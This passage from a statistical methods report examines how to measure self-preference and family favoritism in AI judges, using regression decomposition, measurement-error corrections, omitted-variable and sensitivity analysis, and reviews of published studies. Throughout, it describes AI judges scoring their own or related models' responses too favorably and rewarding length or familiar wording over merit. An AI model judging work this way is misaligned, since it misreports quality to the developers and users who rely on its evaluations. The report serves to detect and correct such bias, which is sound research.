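(1 − reliability) × β_U × (related quality − unrelated quality)

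The error is zero if the two groups are equally good, and it changes sign if the family's responses are worse than its rivals'. A family that trails by half a point should score 0.4 points lower, but the noisy regression accounts for only 0.2. The unexplained 0.2 lowers the residual and can hide real favoritism. Noise therefore makes judges from the families with the best responses look more biased toward their own family, and judges from those with the worst responses look less biased.

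The results in *Play Favorites* partly fit this pattern. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored themselves, while Llama 3 8B, one of the weakest models, did the opposite. Removing the weakest models also lowered every judge's self-preference slightly, as would be expected from noise, because it reduced each judge's lead over its rivals. The paper acknowledges that variation among raters can inflate its estimates. But noise cannot explain much of Llama 3 8B's severity on faithfulness, because noise would need a difference in faithfulness to produce this effect, and the human raters saw almost none.

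The error can also go in the opposite direction when quality and length are correlated, because length then acts as a proxy for the quality that the noisy score misses. Suppose that among unrelated responses, quality rises by half a point per hundred extra words, and the correlation between quality and length is 0.5. The coefficient for quality falls to 0.34, but the one for length rises to 0.53. The explained part is 0.34 × 0.5 + 0.53 × 1 = 0.7, so the residual is correct by coincidence, although far too much of the explained part is attributed to length. If quality rose faster with length, the explained part would be too large and the residual too small.

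A reliability of 0.5 is realistic. In *Play Favorites*, agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.28. It ranged from 0.14 for logical robustness to 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness. Averaging several raters helps. If r is the reliability of one rater, the mean of k raters has a reliability of

k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

If we take alpha as a rough estimate of r, the mean of three raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.54. The paper reports that all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, and notes that alpha can be misleadingly low when most scores are alike. For a regression, though, the low figure is the relevant one, because raters who give nearly every response full marks will often agree without distinguishing good responses from bad.

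The simplest remedy is to collect more ratings. By the same formula, raising the reliability from 0.54 to 0.8 would take eleven raters per response instead of three. On helpfulness, where raters agree more, five would be enough.

An analyst can also correct the coefficient by dividing it by the reliability, which in the example restores 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. This simple version works only if quality is unrelated to the other attributes, and the result depends heavily on the estimate of reliability. *Play Favorites* provides two possible estimates. The raters' agreement implies 0.54, but their scores had an average correlation of only 0.33 with those of a more expert team that rated 210 of the responses. If both teams were equally accurate, that correlation would be the reliability. In the running example, the residual is 0.13 with the first estimate and −0.11 with the second. An analyst should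 therefore show the corrected result for a range of plausible reliabilities.

With a second, separate measure of quality, the analyst doesn't have to choose a reliability. For example, the analyst can split the raters into two panels. Within each group of responses, the analyst uses a regression to predict the first panel's scores from the second panel's scores and the other attributes, then uses these predictions in the decomposition in place of the ratings. Because one panel's random errors cannot predict the other's, the coefficient on quality no longer shrinks. Economists call the second measure an instrument.

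The method fails if both measures make the same mistakes, and Pombal and colleagues found that even AI judges from different families can share errors. It is therefore safer to pair a panel of people with a program's checks, or with AI judges unrelated to the one under test, than to pair two panels of AI judges.

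## Deciding which explained differences are justified

In the running example, quality and length explain 0.7 of the 0.8 points in the raw gap, but those points aren't necessarily deserved. A competitor might accept the 0.4 points for better responses and object to the 0.3 for longer ones. To settle the dispute, someone has to state what makes a response good, regardless of what the judge rewards.

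### Merit, taste and residual

A standard of quality sets a price for each attribute, in the judge's points. Let s be the standard's price for an attribute and β_U the judge's valuation of it in unrelated responses. Pricing the difference in attributes first at s and then at β_U divides the explained part in two:

Y_R − Y_U = s (X_R − X_U) + (β_U − s)(X_R − X_U) + residual

The first term, the merit part, is the number of points the family's lead earns under the standard. The second, the taste part, is how many more or fewer points the judge gives for that lead than the standard does.

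The simplest standard keeps the judge's own price for attributes that should count and sets the others to zero. With quality at 0.8 and length at nothing, the merit part is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the taste part is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the residual is still 0.1. Other standards divide the same gap differently:

| Standard's price for length (quality at 0.8) | Merit | Taste | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, the judge's own price | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
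| 0.1, a mild preference for detail | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0, length counts for nothing | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| −0.2, brevity counts in a response's favor | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Anyone who calls the whole explained part justified has adopted the first row, in which the judge sets the standard for its own verdicts.

A judge can also give the wrong weight to an attribute that everyone agrees should count. If the standard gave a full point for each point of quality, the merit part would be 0.5. The judge would then give the family 0.1 too little for quality and 0.3 too much for length, leaving a taste part of 0.2. Before concluding that the judge undervalues quality, the analyst should check whether its weight on quality looks low only because the quality score is noisy.

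The standard justifies neither the taste part nor the residual. A rival could earn the taste part's 0.3 points by writing longer responses, but only the family can get the residual 0.1. How the points split between these two parts depends on the reference valuation. At the related valuation, the taste part is (0.6 − 0.8) × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0 and the residual is 0.4. The merit part is 0.4 either way, because it depends only on the standard and the difference in attributes.

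Studies that adjust only for quality, as *Play Favorites* does in its main analysis, report the judge's taste and residual bias as a single number. *Play Favorites* acknowledges that combining them can hide self-preference, for example when a judge likes long responses more than people do but writes short ones itself.

The standard can come from human raters. An analyst can regress their ratings on the same attributes and use the coefficients as the standard's weights. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, does something similar for length by subtracting the human annotators' preference for longer responses from the judge's. The difference is what this report calls a taste for length.

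### Correctness, length and style

Correctness most clearly counts as merit on factual questions, where few people would dispute it. It matters much less for a short story or a list of ideas. The importance of following instructions also depends on the task. A response full of commas has failed a user who asked for none, but in an emergency, sound medical advice is still sound in the wrong format. If a judge takes five points off that advice for its format, the deduction reflects the judge's taste, even though the instruction was legitimate.

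Whether length should count depends partly on what the quality score already includes. If raters read each response and scored its usefulness, their scores already reflect what the extra words contributed, and giving length a positive weight would count that contribution twice. If the quality score records only correctness, giving length zero weight leaves thoroughness uncredited. That may be fair when the user wants a date but unfair when they want a survey of the case law. The value of formatting also depends on the request, since a table helps someone compare five phones but would be out of place in a condolence letter.

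AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, already gives models no credit for longer responses. It has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its developers at first left length uncontrolled because people showed a similar preference for longer responses. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, however, model developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a logistic regression that predicts each verdict from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rates.

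Before the length correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. After the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes users want to compare models as if their responses were equally long. Their regression has no separate measure of quality, so if a model's longer responses win because they are more complete, the correction can remove that advantage too.

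Length can affect favoritism as well as the score. Pombal and colleagues divided judges' own outputs into quarters by length and calculated the self-preference ratio for each. On programming problems, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter and 5.32 for the longest. On IFEval, the ratio showed no trend with length. Mistakes may be harder to notice in long programs. Whatever the cause, a single coefficient for length would not capture this pattern.

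People disagree most about tone and style. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) describes a user who asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 said it could not see physical objects before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 gave only a list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. A caveat like this is padding in a list of blue items, but it could be the most valuable sentence in an answer about drug doses.

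A judge's preferences are also most likely to match its family's habits in matters of style. *Beyond the Surface* found that response style and the data used in a judge's later training both influence self-preference. But favoritism may not be confined to style. In a regression on HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found no clear difference in self-preference between criteria about communication quality and criteria about accuracy. The subject of the conversation mattered more. For criteria tagged as emergency referrals, the odds that a judge wrongly favored its own response rose by a further factor of about two.

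How much credit each attribute deserves has to depend on the task, and the analyst should decide this before seeing the results. Biases also vary between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that one, Skywork, lacked the length bias of the other three. The paper recommends deciding which biases are acceptable for a given use before choosing a judge.

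### Familiar text

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Text that is predictable to the model has high likelihood and low perplexity. A model's own writing is generally predictable to it, because it wrote the text by choosing likely words. If judges reward predictable text, they will favor their own writing even when they don't recognize it.

Wataoka and colleagues tested this idea on models from 2023, using 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which a person had compared two responses. They first measured self-preference with a metric based on equal opportunity, a definition of fairness for classifiers. The metric is how often the judge agreed with people when they preferred its own response, minus how often it agreed when they preferred the other response. GPT-4 agreed in 94.5% of the first group and 42.5% of the second, a difference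 of 0.520. This was the largest score among the eight judges, three of which had negative scores.

This metric can be high without any favoritism when the judge also writes the better responses. Suppose that GPT-4's response is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs and that people choose wrongly 10% of the time. They will prefer the other response in 180 pairs and be mistaken in 90 of them. A perfect judge would therefore agree with people in half of those 180 pairs, but in 810 of the 820 pairs where they preferred GPT-4. Its score, the difference between those two rates, would be 0.49, so the figure of 0.520 is weak evidence of bias.

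Wataoka and colleagues next grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses. Four of the six judges they could test favored the more predictable response more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges treated their own responses much like other responses. The researchers conclude that self-preference is essentially a preference for familiar text.

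The evidence does not support such a general conclusion. GPT-4, the judge with the largest self-preference score, was not in this part of the study because its perplexities were unavailable. Four judges had an unusually strong preference for predictable text, but one of them, oasst-pythia-12b, had a negative self-preference score, so this preference does not always produce favoritism.

*Who Judges Matters* tested the idea on family preference, using its grid of four judges and four candidate families. On average, a judge gave each token in a related response about twice the probability it gave tokens in unrelated ones. With controls for quality, style and length, the same-family coefficient was 0.299. Adding the difference in likelihood between the two responses reduced it by 61%, to 0.116, which was still significantly above zero.

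We can't conclude that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, because adding a variable to a logistic regression can change the other coefficients even without confounding. Similar training could also be a common cause, giving two models both similar wording and the same preferences about what to include in an answer. The judge would then favor the answer for its content, even though its wording is also predictable.

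The regression may also attribute too much of the same-family advantage to likelihood. It estimates the coefficient on likelihood from all the responses, and that coefficient may be high because fluent responses are both better and more predictable to every judge. General fluency cannot explain why related text is more predictable than unrelated text, since all four judges scored all four families. But multiplying the likelihood coefficient by the family's lead in likelihood would lower the same-family coefficient even if familiarity itself did not raise scores.

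The 61% drop also doesn't show that any of the favoritism is justified. If a judge favors its family because the text is familiar, the drop helps explain how the bias works. If familiarity is a sign of quality, some of the favoritism it explains may be deserved. Predictable wording can indicate natural prose in a translation, but it may indicate a cliché in a poem or a new scientific idea.

An analyst can partly separate fluency from familiarity by measuring a response's likelihood under several unrelated models as well as under the judge. The average across the unrelated models is a rough measure of fluency and could deserve a positive weight for some tasks. The amount by which the judge's likelihood exceeds that average measures familiarity to the judge. It should have a weight of zero, because the quality of a response does not depend on which model reads it.

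Later studies suggest that familiarity explains only part of self-preference. Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference in the quarter of responses that each of nine open-weight judges found most predictable. The ratio was still 1.48 on programming problems and 1.03 on HealthBench, though it was 0.94 on IFEval, which is not clearly different from 1. This comparison does not hold familiarity fully constant, because a judge's own responses may be the most predictable even within that quarter. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studied judges comparing answers in different languages, found correlations of only −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. Chae and colleagues point out that familiarity cannot explain why a score changes when only the author label changes.

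### Similarity to the judge's own answers

A judge may also favor models whose answers tend to match its own, whatever their wording. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar 39 models were to nine judges, using 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The multiple-choice answers provided the measure of similarity, and the judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer.

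Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two models that each answer 90% of ten-option questions correctly would agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. The researchers' version uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their final choices.

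Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects ability, because a capable judge resembles other capable models. Controlling for accuracy left correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, all significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

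When no answer key exists, agreement with a capable judge is some evidence that an answer is right, which is a reason to count similarity to the judge as merit. That reason no longer applies once the analyst has measured correctness separately. Any points that similarity still earns are mostly a reward for sharing the judge's mistakes, which related models may be more likely to do. Under a standard of correctness, those points belong in the taste part.

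A judge can also reward unrelated models that resemble it, so choosing a judge from outside the family does not remove the reward for similarity. Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, which would make dissimilar judges harder to find.

A response's similarity to the judge's style is a separate attribute. *Who Judges Matters* measured it by comparing numerical representations of the texts and found that it did not predict the judge's support. That measure captures broad meaning and style, and could easily miss habits such as using lists or hedging.

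### Controlling for too much

Adding an attribute to the regression can remove favoritism from the residual even if the favoritism is unfair. Economists face this problem when they control for occupation in studies of pay. Suppose a company pays engineers $50 an hour and clerks $30, whatever their sex. If 80% of the men and 30% of the women are engineers, men average $46 and women $36. Occupation explains the entire $10 gap. But if the company turned equally qualified women away from engineering jobs, controlling for occupation hides the discrimination, because it treats the company's own decision as a characteristic of the worker.

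Leaving occupation out has the opposite weakness. If men and women chose to apply for different jobs, the effect of those choices would be included in the residual and counted as discrimination by the company. Economists therefore learn more from seeing estimates both with and without occupation.

Likelihood under the judge and similarity to its answers can have the same role as occupation. Suppose a judge adds one point for each unit of log-likelihood, and its family's responses are one unit higher in log-likelihood than its rivals' but no better. If the regression omits likelihood, the residual is one point. Adding likelihood moves that point to the explained part and leaves a residual of zero, so the judge's developer could report that no unexplained favoritism remains. The split into merit and taste prevents this misreading because, under a standard that gives familiarity no value, the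 point moves from the residual to the taste part and the merit part stays at zero.

A useful check is whether the attribute would have the same value if another model were the judge. Correctness, word count and the number of bullet points pass this check, but likelihood under the judge and similarity to the judge do not, because they describe the relationship between judge and candidate that is under investigation. The main decomposition should exclude these two attributes. A second one can include them to show how the favoritism might work.

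An attribute can pass this check and still be harmful. A stock phrase that only one model family uses has the same value under every judge, but a judge could use it to recognize responses from related models. The standard still has to specify whether the phrase deserves any points.

### Adding attributes one at a time

Many studies add controls one at a time and credit each with the change it makes to the gap. When attributes are correlated, the credit depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose that among unrelated responses in the running example, quality and length have a correlation of 0.5, and quality rises by half a point per hundred words. The table shows how much of the gap each attribute would seem to explain.

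| | Quality added first | Length added first | Both priced together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.475 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Length | 0.225 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Explained part | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If length enters the regression first, its coefficient is 0.7 instead of 0.3, because longer responses also tend to be better and the regression does not yet control for quality. The decomposition then attributes the entire explained difference to length, and quality seems to explain none of it. If only quality counts as merit, the merit part could be anything from 0 to 0.475, depending on the order the analyst chose.

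*When Do Covariates Matter?* (Gelbach, 2016) avoids dependence on the order in which attributes are added by taking every attribute's coefficient from the regression that contains all of them. The analyst then multiplies each coefficient by the difference in that attribute's mean between the groups, as in the explained part of the decomposition. These contributions add up exactly to the change in the group coefficient.

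*How much do Covariates Matter?*, a tutorial for the Python regression package PyFixest, applies Gelbach's method to American wage data in which men earned 0.474 log points more than women. Ethnicity seemed to explain 0.038 of this gap when it was added to the regression first and 0.022 when it was added last. Gelbach's method attributes 0.023 of the gap to ethnicity.

The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition is a special case of the same approach, so an analyst who fits the full regression to unrelated responses gets the last column of the table. If the regression includes a group indicator, the decomposition uses the shared coefficients instead. When one-ninth of the responses are related, as in the earlier example, quality explains 0.389 points and length explains 0.278.

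The method can also combine attributes into groups, but opposite contributions within a group can cancel. In the wage data, occupation contributes −0.0165 and industry 0.0182. Grouped as "job", they contribute only 0.0017, which makes it look as though jobs hardly matter. A judge's preference for long responses and its dislike of tables could cancel in the same way, so an analyst should report each attribute separately before adding them up.

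## Omitted variables: what the residual may contain

A decomposition can explain the gap only with attributes that the analyst has measured. If the judge also rewards an unmeasured attribute, and responses from related models have more of it, the resulting score advantage ends up in the residual and looks like favoritism. Economists call the missing attribute an omitted variable. Noise in the quality score has a similar effect because it leaves part of quality unmeasured.

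### The omitted-variable formula

Let z be an attribute missing from the regressions, and γ_U the points the judge gives for each unit of it in unrelated responses. Let ψ_U be the increase in z that goes with one more unit of the measured attribute x among unrelated responses. At the unrelated valuation,

residual without z = residual with z + γ_U [(Z_R − Z_U) − ψ_U (X_R − X_U)]

The term in square brackets is the adjusted difference, the family's lead in z beyond what its lead in x would predict. The error is how much the judge values the missing attribute, multiplied by this adjusted difference. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, give this product for a regression with a group indicator. Gelbach uses the same product to calculate the contributions of attributes the analyst has measured.

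In the running example, the residual is 0.1. Suppose every prompt asks for a particular format, which 90% of related responses and 70% of unrelated ones follow, and the judge gives half a point for following it. If format is uncorrelated with quality and length within each group, ψ_U is zero and the omission adds

0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.1

Format then accounts for the whole residual, and the judge gave its family's actual responses no bonus on average. If the judge also gives half a point for format in related responses, the residual at the related valuation falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

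The error is smaller when a measured attribute helps predict the missing one. Suppose among unrelated responses of equal quality, the share following the format rises by 10 percentage points with every extra hundred words. The family's extra length then predicts half of its lead in format, which leaves an adjusted difference of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The omission therefore adds only 0.05 to the residual, and the length coefficient absorbs the rest of the format's effect.

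An omitted variable can also hide favoritism. Suppose the judge deducts half a point for a needless disclaimer, which appears in 50% of related models' responses and 10% of unrelated models' responses. The disclaimers then lower the related models' average score by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points relative to the unrelated models' average. If the analyst leaves disclaimers out and finds a residual of 0.1 points in favor of related models, the judge's actual favoritism is 0.3 points. A residual of zero does not prove that the judge is fair, because an omitted penalty can cancel out favoritism of the same size.

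Quintero and colleagues show that omitted attributes also affect the estimated coefficients. In the running example, the judge seems to give 0.3 points per hundred words to unrelated responses and 0.1 to related ones. But it might score both groups the same way, giving 0.1 points per hundred words and 0.5 points for each worked example, an attribute the regressions omit. If unrelated responses of equal quality contain 0.4 more examples per hundred extra words, and the number of examples does not vary with length in related responses, the estimated length coefficient will be 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 for unrelated responses and 0.1 for related ones.

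A measured attribute can still be partly omitted. If a judge rewards length up to 400 words and ignores it after that, a linear model won't fully capture the effect of length. Quintero and colleagues count such nonlinear effects as omitted variables too.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

The strongest published case of an omitted variable in this field is the judge's own ability. Studies of self-preference often count how many times a judge picks its own incorrect response over a correct one. The judge got these questions wrong itself, so it may also be bad at recognizing a right answer to them, whoever wrote it.

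Suppose a judge accepts 40% of wrong answers to questions it cannot solve and 5% of wrong answers to questions it can solve, regardless of which model wrote them. All of its own wrong answers are to questions it cannot solve. If only half of its rivals' wrong answers are to such questions, it will accept 40% of its own wrong answers and 22.5% of theirs. The formula gives the same difference of 17.5 percentage points by multiplying the groups' difference in the missing attribute (0.5) by that attribute's effect on the acceptance rate (0.35).

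*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* introduces an "evaluator quality baseline" to remove this effect. For each question, the researchers start with a pair in which the judge's response is worse than an opponent's, according to an answer key or another outside label. They then find a proxy, which is a third model's response to the same question that is also worse than the opponent's. The judge compares its own response and the proxy separately with the opponent's response, seeing each pair in both orders.

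Let s be the probability the judge gives to a vote for the worse response. The statistic is

T = mean of [s(own response) − s(proxy)]

If a question has several proxies, the researchers average them. A judge that errs only because the question is hard should be equally likely to choose either of the worse responses, so T should be zero. A paired t-test shows whether T is significantly above zero.

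The researchers applied the baseline to four previous experiments. Earlier sections discussed three of them. The fourth, by Mahbub and Feng, tested whether rewording responses to disguise their author reduces self-preference.

| Original experiment | Tasks | Source of the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Mathematics, factual knowledge, code | Answer keys and program tests |
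| *Beyond the Surface* | General instructions, truthfulness, translation | Majority vote of three AI judges |
| Panickssery and colleagues | News summaries | GPT-5.2 |
| Mahbub and Feng | Reading comprehension | Answer key |

The study covered 16 judges and 37,448 pairs. It reports that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline, and that 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. The table below gives some individual results in percentage points. The votes for proxies can be calculated by subtraction.

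| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse response | Votes for proxies | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge (MMLU) | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, truthfulness | 28.9 | 16.6 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 42.4 | 39.3 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics (MATH500) | 48.1 | 49.6 | −1.5 |
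| Llama 3.2 3B, knowledge (MMLU) | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

The first five values of T were significantly above zero. In mathematics, seven of the eleven judges had a T below zero. On MMLU, seven of the eleven, including all five Qwen judges, had a T significantly above zero.

Some high figures are less alarming when compared with the baseline. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave 99.6% of its vote to its own wrong answers when the correct answer came from Mistral 7B, a much weaker model. It also gave about 94.7% to other models' wrong answers in the same position, so authorship can account for only about five percentage points.

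It also changes which judges look worst. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-3B had the highest original figure, 50.1%, and a T of −0.4. Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest original figures, 25.8%, but the highest T, 10.3. A developer who picked a judge by the original figures could have chosen the one with the most self-preference.

Writing out reasoning before the verdict helped judges less than Chen and colleagues had found. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B's T rose from −2.8 without written reasoning to 18.4 with it. Qwen2.5-7B's T rose from 9.4 to 18.9 in mathematics but fell from 10.3 to −4.8 on MMLU. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate overall without making it treat its own mistakes the same way as other models' mistakes.

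### What the 89.6% measures

The original self-preference figure and T measure different things. The original figure is the share of votes that a judge gives to its own worse response, and T is the difference between two such shares. A fair judge that guessed at random would score 50% on the first and 0 on the second. So if 10.4% of self-preference exceeds the baseline, it is wrong to conclude that the other 89.6% is not bias.

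Suppose a judge gives 50% of its vote to any wrong response and adds 5 points if the response is its own. Its original figure is 55% and its T is 5, a drop of 91%. The judge's bias was 5 points all along, so the drop measures how much the original figure overstated the bias, not how much proven bias the baseline removed.

The 89.6% average can be reproduced from the published results as the plain mean of the relative drops in T for 50 combinations of judge and task, leaving out the news summaries. A drop exceeds 100% when T falls below zero, so Llama 3.2 3B's fall from 18.7 to −12.6 on MMLU counts as 167%. Capping each drop at 100% would lower the mean to about 85%. The conference's summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes self-preference as absent in 89.6% of reported instances, which cannot be right if about half of the findings are still significant.

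The individual values of T are therefore more informative than the average. Many small judges had no detectable self-preference in mathematics or code, but several large ones did. Almost all of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, but GPT-5's leniency toward its own failed code suggests that newer judges can still favor themselves.

### Whether the proxies are a fair match

The baseline matches responses only on being worse than the opponent's, so they can still differ in how much worse they are. A fair judge might give 45% of its vote to a response with a small error and 20% to one that makes no sense. If the judge had written the first and the second were the proxy, T would be 25 points without any favoritism. If the roles were reversed, T would be −25 points and could hide a real preference.

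The news summaries may be an example of this. GPT-4's proxies came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all released after GPT-4. Their weaker summaries may have been better than GPT-4's weaker ones, which would explain a T of −22.8 at least as well as a GPT-4 bias against its own summaries.

Multiple-choice questions allow only a few wrong answers, but a judge's own wrong answer is usually the one it believes, while a proxy may have chosen a different one. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges told to grade against a reference answer often failed to follow it when it contradicted their beliefs. This problem nearly vanished when the researchers substituted a reference that agreed with the judge's belief. So a positive T could come from belief instead of authorship.

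The researchers tested both concerns on mathematics, knowledge and code. In one check, they kept only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. In another, they kept only the two proxy models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives T in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets, for the three judges with the largest T when all proxies are included.

| Judge | All proxies | Same wrong answer | Two closest in accuracy |
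|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |

These averages don't match the main results, which imply 16.5 for Qwen2.5-72B, so they are useful mainly for comparing the columns. The first check supports the paper's conclusion that the choice of proxies makes no difference to its findings, since all three judges still favor their own response over another model's response with the same wrong answer. Shared belief in that answer cannot explain this preference, though a judge may still find its own reasoning more convincing. The second check gives weaker support, because only Qwen2.5-72B's preference remains more than two standard errors above zero, and the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether the other two judges' preference has gone.

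Several other checks support the matching on average. A judge's win rate correlated at 0.85 with the average win rate of its proxies, so strong judges mostly had strong proxies. Using a judge's siblings as proxies could have hidden self-preference, since the judge may favor them too, but leaving them out raised the mean T only from 2.0 to 2.3 points. Using more proxies per question also made little difference. These checks don't ensure a close match on any particular question.

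For open-ended tasks, the label "worse" is uncertain. In the replication of *Beyond the Surface*, three AI judges supplied this label. They agreed with each other fairly well (0.60 to 0.68 after correcting for chance), but AI judges can share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, three judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. If the three wrongly label an evaluated judge's response as worse, that judge's correct vote for its own response counts as self-preference. The researchers who ran the replication acknowledge the problem and recommend human labels for future work.

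The paper's last argument uses the entropy of each vote, which is highest when the judge is split 50–50 and zero when it is certain. Judges that were uncertain about their own worse responses were about as uncertain about the proxies, with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers take this as a sign that confusion drives the votes. However, entropy doesn't show which response the judge favors. A judge that gives the proxy 30% of its vote and its own response 70% has the same entropy in both cases, so this test could miss a very large bias.

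### How strong a missing attribute must be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an omitted attribute would have to be to change the conclusion. Its simplest version uses the omitted-variable formula. To erase the residual of 0.1 in the running example, an attribute worth half a point needs an adjusted difference of 20 percentage points between the groups, and one worth a full point needs 10. At the related valuation, where the residual is 0.4, the half-point attribute would need a difference of 80 percentage points. Few attributes differ that much, so the second residual is much harder to explain by an omitted attribute.

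Cinelli and Hazlett measure strength by the share of variation that an attribute explains, which allows for any number of missing attributes in any units. Their method uses a single regression with a group indicator. Suppose the running example has 1,000 responses, half from five models in the judge's family and half from five rivals. The indicator's coefficient is then 0.25, the average of the two residuals. Suppose its standard error is 0.08. The regression has four coefficients, leaving 996 degrees of freedom.

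t = 0.25 / 0.08 = 3.125

f² = t² / 996 = 0.0098

robustness value = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²) = 0.094

The robustness value means that, after accounting for what is already in the regression, a missing attribute could erase the residual if it explained 9.4% of the remaining variation in both family membership and the judge's scores, but not if it explained less than 9.4% of each. For comparison, the software output in *sensitivity analysis* gives a robustness value of 13.9% for Cinelli and Hazlett's own example, a study of whether people injured in attacks in Darfur became more favorable to peace.

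They also calculate an extreme case, in which the missing attributes explain all the remaining variation in scores. To account for the whole residual, the attributes would then need to explain only t² / (t² + 996), or about 1%, of the remaining variation in family membership. This case is usually far-fetched in social science, but less so for an AI judge. At fixed settings, a judge tends to give the same text nearly the same score, so properties of the text determine nearly all of the variation. A model's habits can also make its family easy to identify. The residual remains only if the judge does not reward most of the habits that identify the family.

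Whether 9.4% is large depends on which attributes might be missing, so analysts often compare it with an attribute they have measured. In the same regression, quality explains 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 points and length explains 0.2. A missing attribute would have to contribute more than length and about 70% as much as quality. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that such informal comparisons can mislead because omitting an attribute also distorts the estimates for the measured ones, and they provide formal bounds instead.

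A study of desired pay shows how hard the result can be to interpret. *Gender gap in the desired wages* (Fukai, Kawata and colleagues, 2025) examined the lowest pay that 2.9 million Japanese job seekers said they would accept. Women's figure was 17.6 percentage points below men's, and 14.8 points remained after adjusting for age, region and desired occupation. Missing factors about one-third as strong as occupation could account for all of the remainder. Occupation explained only 3.5 points of the gap, so "strong" must refer to how well a factor predicts sex and desired pay, not to how many points it contributes. Fukai and colleagues consider one-third substantial, but their data lacked skills and work experience, which could plausibly be that strong.

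Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, examines a more common argument, that a coefficient is trustworthy if it hardly moves when the analyst adds controls. This stability is informative only if the measured attributes resemble the missing ones, and the analyst must also consider how much the controls improve the prediction. If adding a readability score leaves the residual unchanged but explains almost none of the variation in the judge's scores, the test has little value.

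A simplified version of Oster's correction appears in *42.3 Coefficient Stability*:

corrected residual = b₁ − δ (b₀ − b₁) (R_max − R₁) / (R₁ − R₀)

| Term | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Gap without controls | 0.8 |
| b₁ | Coefficient with controls | 0.25 |
| R₀ | Share of score variation explained without controls | 0.08 |
| R₁ | Share explained with controls | 0.35 |
| R_max | Share that measured and missing attributes could explain together | To be chosen |
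| δ | How closely the missing attributes track family membership, relative to the measured ones | To be chosen |

The two values of R are invented. If the missing attributes track membership as closely as quality and length do, δ is 1, and the residual falls to zero once R_max reaches 0.47. Economists usually have to guess R_max, but an analyst of AI judges can estimate it by having the judge score the same responses twice, since no property of the text can explain variation between runs. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9, R_max is about 0.9, and a δ of only 0.22 would eliminate the residual.

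Both methods still rely on the analyst's judgment. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) develops alternatives for cases where the missing attribute is correlated with the measured ones, as clarity surely is with quality. In the paper's application, one set of results was robust or not depending on the reader's choice of cutoff. Turning subject knowledge into limits on these numbers remains an open problem, according to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025).

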